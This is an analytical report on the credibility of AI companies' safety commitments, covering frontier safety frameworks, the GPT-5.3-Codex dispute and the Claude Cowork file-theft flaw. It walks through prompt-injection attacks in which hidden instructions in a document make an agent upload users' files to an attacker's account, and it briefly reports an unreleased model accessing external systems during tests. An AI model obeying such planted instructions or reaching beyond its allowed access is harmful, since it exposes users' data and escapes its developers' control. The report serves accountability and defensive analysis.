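# Whether an AI company's safety commitments are credible when its products ship known vulnerabilities

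## What the companies promise and what a known vulnerability is

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell chatbots, coding tools and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user and often have access to files, email or the web. They also publish safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will or will not do to prevent harm from their AI. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, for instance, describes safety as "core to our mission". Yet these companies sometimes release products with flaws they have already been told about. Anthropic released its agent Claude Cowork with a weakness that let attackers steal users' files. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes the weakness as "known-but-unresolved". The question is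 whether such a release gives anyone reason to doubt the company's promises, and if so, which ones. Companies make at least three kinds of promise and tend to use the word "safety" for all of them.

### Three kinds of promise

The safety promises that get the most attention are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies companies publish for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Under most of these policies, the company names an ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that has the ability. One such ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is giving novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical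 threats.

Most of these frameworks also contain a section on security, but they mostly make no promises about ordinary product bugs. METR found that eleven of the twelve policies commit to protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. That has little to do with protecting a customer's documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that it is voluntary, covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other concerns to other policies. An agent that leaked one user's tax return would not violate it. There are limited exceptions, such as Cohere's framework, which covers the generation of insecure code.

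The promise to secure products and users' data appears in places such as security pages and the policies that tell outsiders how to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. More than nine in ten of the policies they found include a general commitment to working with outsiders on security, but fewer give a timetable. Among policies that mention AI, 65% give some expected time for a response or a repair, compared with 31% of the rest. The wording ranges from "within 90 days" to a promise to reply as soon as possible. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no reporting channel, though among those that build models the figure was 8%.

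The companies also make promises about how the model itself will behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should act. The company distinguishes human misuse, where a person uses the AI for bad ends, from misalignment, where the AI's own behaviour departs from human values, instructions, goals or intent. Misalignment can cause harm without an attacker, as when a user makes a reasonable request and gets a harmful response.

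One flaw can involve more than one promise. If an agent obeys a stranger's hidden instruction and sends out its user's files, that is a product-security failure. By OpenAI's broad definition, the agent has also acted against its user's intent. Tricking a chatbot into swearing concerns only the promise about behaviour, while tricking it into helping with a nerve agent concerns the promise about catastrophe. Even in the second case, a single success doesn't necessarily break the promise. Anthropic says it will maintain its defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons and expects them to hold, but it declines to guarantee that they will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

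### The flaws and how companies hear of them

A known vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit or that can cause harm, and that the company had evidence of before release or while the product was on sale. A company can launch a product in good faith, receive a report of a weakness a week later, and from then on be selling a product with a known vulnerability. The exposure window is the time during which users have a product with a weakness that its vendor knows about.

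Many of the disputed cases involve prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. In a harmless example reported by the Daily Dot, a LinkedIn user named Mattis put a line in his profile asking for a flan recipe. A recruiter's AI tool collected the profile, fed the text to a language model, and sent Mattis an email containing the recipe, though he had never touched the recruiter's software. If the line had asked for the recruiter's inbox to be forwarded, and the tool had access to that inbox, the same method could have stolen the recruiter's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to developers who join their own instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt and rely on a boundary that the model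 does not enforce. David C doubts that anyone will ever close this gap completely.

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model produces what its developer meant it to refuse. The person typing is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection that person is usually the victim. One reason Google gives for not paying for jailbreak reports is that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. That reasoning is fair for rude jokes but much less so for weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session.

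Outsiders find many of these flaws. A bug bounty programme pays them to report flaws within a stated scope; 40% of the companies in the study by Piao and colleagues ran one. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay protects users while engineers work on the flaw. The private report also creates a dated record of when the company learned of the problem, which helps anyone who later asks what the company knew.

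A vendor may reject a report as out of scope, meaning that its programme does not accept that kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues found that 10 of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks and 1 of 7 for hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact. These numbers are small because only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws at all. Eight companies excluded flaws because they wanted more evidence of a real security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five because, they said, such flaws do not reproduce reliably. OpenAI's reason was that problems in the model itself are not separate bugs that its engineers can fix directly.

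When a company rules a reported flaw out of scope for its bug bounty, it decides only that it won't pay for the report. The flaw may still be real, and the company may still work on it. OpenAI, among others, takes such reports through a separate, unpaid channel. A published exclusion also shows that the company knows about that class of flaw, because it had to identify the class to exclude it.

### Four degrees of knowledge

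"They knew" can mean very different things. It helps to separate four degrees:

1. **A general class of weakness.** Every company that sells an agent knows that prompt injection exists. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks it first among attacks on applications built on language models, and Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the group's Ariel Fogel still considers it an "unresolved problem". This is enough to tell engineers to limit what an agent can do. It doesn't tell them which line of code to change.

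2. **A specific report.** Someone has told the company that a particular product fails in a particular way. Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions in a Word document could make its Copilot assistant copy them into new documents, which then carried the attack further. Microsoft had 144 days to work on it. At the end of July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a running log of such attacks, wrote that no mitigation yet covered the full class. Reports can be mistaken or inflated, so what a company owes at this point is a prompt and honest check.

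3. **A reproduced report.** The company, or someone independent, has made the attack work. From here on the argument can only be about how bad the flaw is and what to do about it. Companies seldom announce that they have reached this point, but it sometimes slips out. When Ayush Paul showed that a web-reading tool in Claude could leak a user's name, home city and employer, Anthropic paid no bounty, on the ground that it had already found the flaw itself. According to Willison, it has since closed the hole. The refusal told the public that Anthropic had known, though not for how long.

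4. **A flaw already exploited.** Someone has used the weakness against a real person or a working system, and the company can no longer treat the risk as theoretical. The flan email belongs here, since a live recruiting tool did what a stranger told it to.

Blame tends to increase down the list, but not always. The flan email was an actual exploit and hurt nobody, while a company that knows about prompt injection only in general terms but gives an agent full access to a bank account takes a serious risk. Much of the public argument over these cases comes from people using "known" to mean different degrees of knowledge. A critic can correctly say the company knew, meaning that everybody knew about the class of vulnerability, while the company correctly answers that the report was new, meaning that it described a new route.

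### Why companies ship flaws they know about

A company can leave a known vulnerability unfixed without acting in bad faith, because it has a limited number of engineers and always has more reports than they can handle in a week. A fix, which removes a flaw, may need a redesign, so the team settles for a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less damaging. OpenAI has argued that unwanted model outputs usually take substantial research to solve. That is plausible for flaws in the model itself, but it is a weaker excuse for an ordinary mistake in the software around the model.

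Competition adds to the pressure to ship quickly. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic is discussing catastrophic risk and says this situation has not yet arisen, but a product manager with a rival's launch a week away faces a smaller version of the same problem. The software industry responded to similar pressure with a strategy that the security engineer Ross Anderson, quoted by Piao and colleagues, summarized as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

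People also disagree in good faith about how severe a flaw is. The researcher who found it has good reason to think it important, while the employee who triages it has seen many others that came to nothing. GitHub's policy openly accepts some low risks as a tradeoff between security and usability.

But the low risk may fall mostly on users. When an agent leaks a file, the user loses the file, and the vendor may lose nothing unless the story gets out. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party who decides. The scope rules offer some evidence of it. Nine of the ten policies that mention model extraction, in which an attacker copies the vendor's own model, accept reports of it, and Piao and colleagues suspect that this is because the vendor's property is at stake. Falsehoods told to users were in scope for only one company in seven. However,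 all nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data also accept reports of it, even though the victims are mostly customers.

OpenAI also argues that releasing systems step by step shows how people really use and misuse them, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This is a good argument for accepting flaws nobody has found yet, but a much weaker one for accepting a flaw already reported to the company, because the company didn't need the release to learn about it.

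### What "credible" means

In this report, a promise is credible if it changes what the company does when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Credibility is separate from sincerity, since executives can make a promise sincerely and still break it to ship on schedule, while a cynical company can keep one because a regulator is watching. Easy compliance is weak evidence of credibility, because a company that repairs a bug in an afternoon would probably have done so without any promise.

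Companies do sometimes keep their safety commitments even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. The pause was a real setback for a company racing its competitors, although such an incident would also have given it other reasons to stop.

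Companies have also loosened their promises as those promises came closer to constraining them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version keeps some firm plans, but Anthropic now describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and says it cannot follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped an earlier pledge not to release any model it rated above "medium risk", though some experts praised the same update for its clearer risk categories. Changing a policy in public is not the same as breaking it, and a narrow promise that a company can keep may be worth more than a broad one that it can't. Still, if a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise was always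 less binding than its original wording suggested.

A known flaw just before a launch is a small test of this kind, because repairing it may delay the launch. Judging such a case from public evidence starts with the exact wording of the promise in force at the time, followed by how much the company knew and when. The next questions are whether a fix existed or only a mitigation, and what either would have required. How competitors handled the same weakness also matters, because a lapse shared by the whole industry is weak evidence about any one company. The last questions are what the release implies about the promise, and whether publicity, customers or the law would get the flaw repaired if the promise did not.

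## Finding out what a company has committed itself to

Outsiders can't show that OpenAI has broken its statement that safety is "core to our mission", because the company can describe any release as serving the mission. Its *Preparedness Framework* is more useful because in it OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". To test a promise like this, an outsider has to write down its exact words, its date, the harms it covers, what triggers it, what the company must then do, the exceptions, and who decides whether the company has done it.

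The exact words matter because companies mix promises with forecasts. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the higher "Critical" level. It also wrote that if a model did reach Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI broke a promise if it kept developing a Critical model before it had specified the safeguards, but it only got a forecast wrong if it updated the framework too late.

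### What the frameworks cover

Google DeepMind organizes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The table compares it with the other two policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
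| Harms covered | Existential threats, destabilization of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, and in some areas "significant" harm |
| Example of a trigger | A model can greatly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | A model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | A model gives attackers enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe harm |
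| Required action | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external deployment |
| Exceptions | No guarantee against attackers who keep adapting | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | May count rivals' weak protections as a reason its own release adds little risk |
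| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the safety group and can act without it, though the board may reverse their decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a decision that rests heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. Anthropic also plans a roughly yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures. Google names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, fairly calls the policy's one-paragraph governance section "thin".

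OpenAI's and Google's exceptions look similar, but it would be easier to tell when OpenAI had used its exception. Before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards in response to a rival, it must confirm what the rival did, judge that its own change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce that change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google lists other companies' models among the factors it may weigh, so it could rely on them without telling anyone.

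### Whether they cover a leaking agent

Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a customer's files to a stranger. None of the three frameworks covers harm that small, and their triggers are model capabilities rather than bug reports. A critic would therefore be wrong to accuse Anthropic of violating its Responsible Scaling Policy by shipping such an agent.

OpenAI's framework comes close to a commitment to fix known vulnerabilities in its products. The security practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models include addressing known vulnerabilities "through consistent patching and corrective actions", as well as bug bounties and attack testing of OpenAI's product systems. But the list gives no deadline for patching, and it is in an appendix that OpenAI introduces as illustrative. Leaving a serious product flaw open for a year would be hard to reconcile with "consistent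 patching", but a delay of a few weeks would not.

Other statements look like promises to customers only when quoted out of context. Google writes about building security into every layer of its AI systems, including applications, but the passage is about preventing the theft of model weights. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) describes plans to "quickly deploy patches", but those plans concern employees' devices, and Anthropic calls them non-binding.

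A reported flaw falls under a framework if it defeats a safeguard the framework relies on. OpenAI promises that if it has reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. But a known jailbreak doesn't automatically stop a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat a monitor meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" because it had other safeguards in place, and said it would remedy them. It had promised to minimize the risk sufficiently, which is a weaker commitment than promising to have no known vulnerabilities, though critics may still think the decision unwise.

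For ordinary product flaws, a company's statements about the product are a better place to look. In the same system card, OpenAI states that, partly to prevent prompt injection and data theft, its Codex coding agent has no network access by default and can edit files only in the current workspace. Anyone can test the network restriction by installing Codex and checking whether the agent can reach the internet with the default settings. Users can turn on network access, though OpenAI warns that this may lead to prompt injection and leaked passwords. If an attacker stole files from an agent with the default settings, the theft would contradict OpenAI's description, but it would not if the user had turned on network access. One can still ask whether OpenAI should leave that risk to users.

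Google's statements about products are mostly about its process. In its responsibility report, Google (2026) describes launch reviews for applications as well as models, and monitoring after launch. A product that ships with a known flaw doesn't necessarily break this promise, because the reviewers may have seen the flaw and accepted it. Anthropic's framework leaves harms that are less than catastrophic to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers, so a complaint about an agent that leaks data has to be based on something else, such as the company's policy on reported flaws.

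Companies now publish separate documents for legal compliance too. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the "foundation". The new document has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a section on responding to critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. An outsider should therefore note which document a promise comes from, since the voluntary one and the legal one may differ.

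### The White House commitments of 2023

An older set of promises deals more directly with flaws that outsiders find. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the commitments covered.

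The third commitment was about securing model weights. The fourth was meant to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example through bounties, contests and prizes, or by including AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes. Neither of the two indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the fourth requires a company to fix what outsiders report. A company could pay a researcher promptly, leave the flaw open for a year, and still satisfy both.

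The scope was also narrow. The July text applied to models more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's best one. An agent running on a small model might fall outside both versions.

It is less clear whether the companies still stand by these commitments. The signatories intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, that did not undo the commitments. OpenAI published a progress statement in October 2023, which AGORA, a database of AI policies, records as *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. The current frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention the commitments. Leaving them out doesn't withdraw them, but a critic should look for a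 recent reaffirmation before citing them as a current promise. A company could also argue that newer laws have replaced them.

To make the commitments testable, Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording to stay as close as possible to what the companies had signed. This works well for bug bounties, which a company either has or doesn't, but badly for whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, since almost any company with such a team could answer yes. A promise like that is too vague to break, so an outsider shouldn't give a company credit for keeping it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

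The frameworks have the same weakness in places. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That overstates the problem a little, because some of the framework's requirements are specific enough for OpenAI to violate. But the phrase "sufficiently minimized" lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient.

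Commitments are easier to check when they contain figures, as Anthropic's early policy shows. In October 2024 the company listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified, a sixfold buffer for further growth in its models. These lapses were minor, and it is to Anthropic's credit that it published them, but they were visible only because the policy contained figures. In the new version, Anthropic extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. It argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but removing the sixfold figure left outsiders with less to check.

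### Following a promise through its revisions

A company is accountable for the version of its policy in force when it acted. A model that Anthropic released in January 2026 falls under version 2.2 of its policy, and one released that March falls under version 3.0. Anthropic's updates page lists every version since September 2023 and, for several of them, links to redlines (copies marked up to show each change). Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024.

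Outside archives help readers catch edits that a company doesn't announce. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated records of policy pages, each with a hash, a code computed from the text that changes if the text does. In August 2026 it flagged a change to OpenAI's page on its governance framework, but the change was a different featured article. Someone still has to read the changes such a service finds.

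Companies can make important changes in small updates. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in what it called a "minor revision". Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing that all regular-clearance staff would see its unredacted risk reports, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes in its changelog, but few people read changelogs.

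The big change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic calls this version a comprehensive rewrite and lists no redline for it, so a reader has to compare the old and new texts. In version 2.2, Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

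Anthropic also spells out how its competitive position would affect its decision to delay models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, or that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. But if it is level with a careless competitor, which is when a delay would put it at the greatest disadvantage, it promises only to "strongly consider" one.

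Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy is that the total risk depends on every developer, while the old policy bound the company whatever the others did. It also says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy does add some things to check, including a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of goals.

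Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Other critics argued more narrowly that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the original. That complaint is well founded, since Anthropic itself describes the old commitment as independent of what rivals did. The wording doesn't show whether Khlaaf is right about the motive.

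Khlaaf also argued that Anthropic's policy had neglected the everyday harms of current chatbots from the start. If so, the 2026 rewrite is poor evidence about how the company handles product flaws. The policy did not cover a leaking agent before the change and still does not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

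Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the allegation and OpenAI's reply. The accusation was serious because since January a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

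The dispute is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*, the row for models with High ability in cybersecurity. One line in the safeguards column requires protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning deployment for use inside OpenAI. The protections must meet OpenAI's High standard, and the line refers to an appendix for details. It contains no further condition. But according to the next column, which describes the risk, models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

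The Midas Project read the line on safeguards literally, to mean that a model with High cyber ability needs them. OpenAI argued that the condition in the neighbouring column also applies to the safeguards, so a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and would clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

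A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which internal experts had confirmed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

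OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the next column, and OpenAI includes autonomy in its description of one of those risks. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also links it to a report on misalignment safeguards.

But the appendix that the disputed line refers to supports the opposite reading. It lists several claims OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including that the model lacks autonomous capability, which tests of long-range autonomy are supposed to support. So a lack of autonomy is one way for OpenAI to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to provide evidence for it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It also admitted that its non-real-time monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report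 on internal deployment.

OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because proxy tests and its own experts had found no sign of it. If it had required the same certainty about autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

Overall, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI may still have acted in good faith, since companies do write unclear tables. But it published its clarification in the system card for the model whose release depended on it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always meant the rule that way.

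The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's statement the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach Critical. A new version could settle what OpenAI requires of future models with High cyber ability, but the April 2025 text would still apply to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

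## Finding out what the company knew before release

Companies rarely publish their internal records of reported flaws, so an outsider has to work out what a company knew when it released a product from researchers' blogs, help pages, launch announcements and news reports. The simplest way is to build a timeline that lists the date of each event, who first wrote about it and when, and whether that person saw it themselves.

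The file-theft flaw that PromptArmor publicized in Claude Cowork is a good case to practise on because outsiders documented much of the story as it happened. But nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly when the company fixed the flaw.

### How far to trust each kind of source

The person who found a flaw usually gives the best account of when they reported it and how the company replied. But researchers and security firms gain from publicity. PromptArmor offers a free guide to Cowork's controls on the same page that describes its attack. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a later attack on Claude, then points readers to a service from Luz's employer, Oasis Security, for managing what agents can access. A commercial motive is more likely to affect how severe a flaw sounds than the date of a report, because the company can easily disprove a false date. It's therefore reasonable to trust these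 sources on dates and demonstrations, and to be more careful with their descriptions of severity.

Companies know the most about what happened internally, but they choose what to disclose. An admission that embarrasses the company deserves a lot of weight. Silence is much weaker evidence, since companies sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. Product documentation shows the minimum a company knew, because if a help page warns of a risk, the company knew about that risk when it wrote the page. Outsiders should keep dated copies of documentation, as they should with policies.

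News reports are most useful when a journalist has obtained a statement from the company. Otherwise they tend to repeat the researcher's claims, and five articles that rely on one blog post amount to one source. They also add mistakes. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* and Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) both place the original flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The researcher had found it in Code Interpreter, a feature of Claude's chat service, and the similar name may explain the confusion. The mistake matters because it misidentifies which users were at risk.

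### The October report

*Claude Pirate*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, described the flaw. Anthropic had recently let its chat service connect to the internet while running code. The code ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that could reach only a short list of approved destinations. Anthropic called the default setting "Package managers only", after the services programmers use to download software, but the list also included Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude.

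Any Anthropic customer can upload files through that API. Rehberger found that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude copy a user's private conversation and upload it to an attacker's account. Claude refused his instructions for a while, and he had to experiment before he found a reliable version.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. An hour later he received a reply closing the ticket as "explicitly out of scope" on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He objected that the weakness was in the default network settings. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote. He had the better argument, because the open upload route was part of the ordinary software around the model.

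Rehberger then published his findings, and on 30 October he added a correction. Anthropic had told him that such flaws were in scope after all, that the ticket should have stayed open, and that it would work on what he called a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic contacted him only after he published.

The ticket is private, so the October dates depend on Rehberger's account. They are probably right, because Anthropic could easily contradict them and because he also recorded the correction, which made the company look better than his original post had.

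The correction establishes less than some later accounts suggest. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had "acknowledged" the vulnerability but not fixed it. Embrace The Red records that Anthropic accepted the report as in scope, but Rehberger doesn't mention the company reproducing the attack or promising a fix. SecurityWeek asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation, but printed no answer.

Still, Anthropic knew about prompt injection in general before Rehberger wrote. Its documentation warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. By 30 October the company also had a specific report, which someone acting for it had considered twice. Rehberger's post even suggested a possible fix, which was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic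 got in touch after the post appeared, so its staff had probably seen the suggestion.

### The launch and the demonstration

PromptArmor wrote in an undated post that Cowork had launched "two days ago". On the evening of 14 January, Willison (2026) wrote about PromptArmor's demonstration, which puts the launch on 12 January 2026, 79 days after Rehberger's report and 74 days after Anthropic's correction.

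Anthropic launched Cowork as a "research preview" for subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month. It presented Cowork as an agent that could sort downloads or turn documents into a spreadsheet for people who don't write code. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that Anthropic boasted of building it in a week and a half. Unless Anthropic held the finished product for a couple of months before launching it, it built all of Cowork after the exchange with Rehberger.

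In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents. The user then adds a document found online, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Cowork to use it to analyse the files. Cowork uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor ran this test with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's weaker models. In a test with a different scenario, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route.

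In *Introducing Cowork, a powerful new tool for your desktop* (2026), a thread on the NPPS members mailing list at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one member advised colleagues to avoid Cowork outside careful experiments but added that the attack needed "some contrivance". The victim does have to bring in a poisoned file, but office workers often download templates and guides from strangers, and Anthropic was selling Cowork as a tool for working through folders of such files. Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor reports a theft by real attackers.

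Before Cowork launched, Rehberger had identified the cause of the flaw in the chat service as an approved destination that accepted uploads to anyone's account. Anthropic gave Cowork the same approved destination. It would therefore be a weak defence for Anthropic to say that nobody had reported the flaw in Cowork earlier, because Cowork didn't exist, or to point out that the chat service ran code on Anthropic's servers and Cowork ran it on the user's own computer.

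The company's warnings are a better defence. Anthropic told users that Cowork had "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". Security Boulevard reports that the company also advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, limit its internet access to trusted sites and watch for signs of prompt injection. Anthropic said that users choose which folders Cowork can see, and it described the safety of agents as an area the industry was still developing.

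These warnings were honest, and a careful user who followed them would have lost little, but they were general. In the warnings that PromptArmor and Security Boulevard quote, Anthropic did not tell users that it had received a report of a specific way files could be extracted. Willison said it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognize "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor added that Anthropic was telling people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize their desktops.

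Two days after the demonstration, on 16 January, Apostol reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which Cowork runs code, and to improve how it handled the vulnerable API. Anthropic made this promise after PromptArmor's post, but that order doesn't prove the publicity caused it. Also on 16 January, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan, according to a note Willison added to his review.

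That second release has had less attention than the first, but it is better evidence of what Anthropic knew. The October report could have been lost between teams before 12 January. But by 16 January, before Anthropic offered Cowork to more people, a security firm had reproduced the attack in the product, journalists had asked about it, and the company was saying it still intended to fix the problem.

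### The cause and the repair

Anthropic explained the flaw later in 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*, a post on its engineering blog. Cowork's network traffic passed through a proxy, a checkpoint that compared each destination with the approved list. Anthropic's API had to be on the list because Cowork can't work without it. The proxy therefore let the data through to the API without checking whose account would receive it.

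Max McGuinness and four fellow engineers draw a sensible lesson from this in their post. They had thought of the list as a set of safe places, but they now think that approving a destination lets an attacker use everything it can do, which here included storing files for other customers. Anthropic's defences in the model stop most hidden instructions, but the engineers accept that some will always get through, so they want the surrounding software to limit the damage.

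The engineers fixed this with a second proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests carrying the credentials Cowork issued for that session. If hidden instructions supply someone else's credentials, the proxy rejects the request. They put the proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program. The method differs in detail from the one Rehberger suggested in October but follows the same principle.

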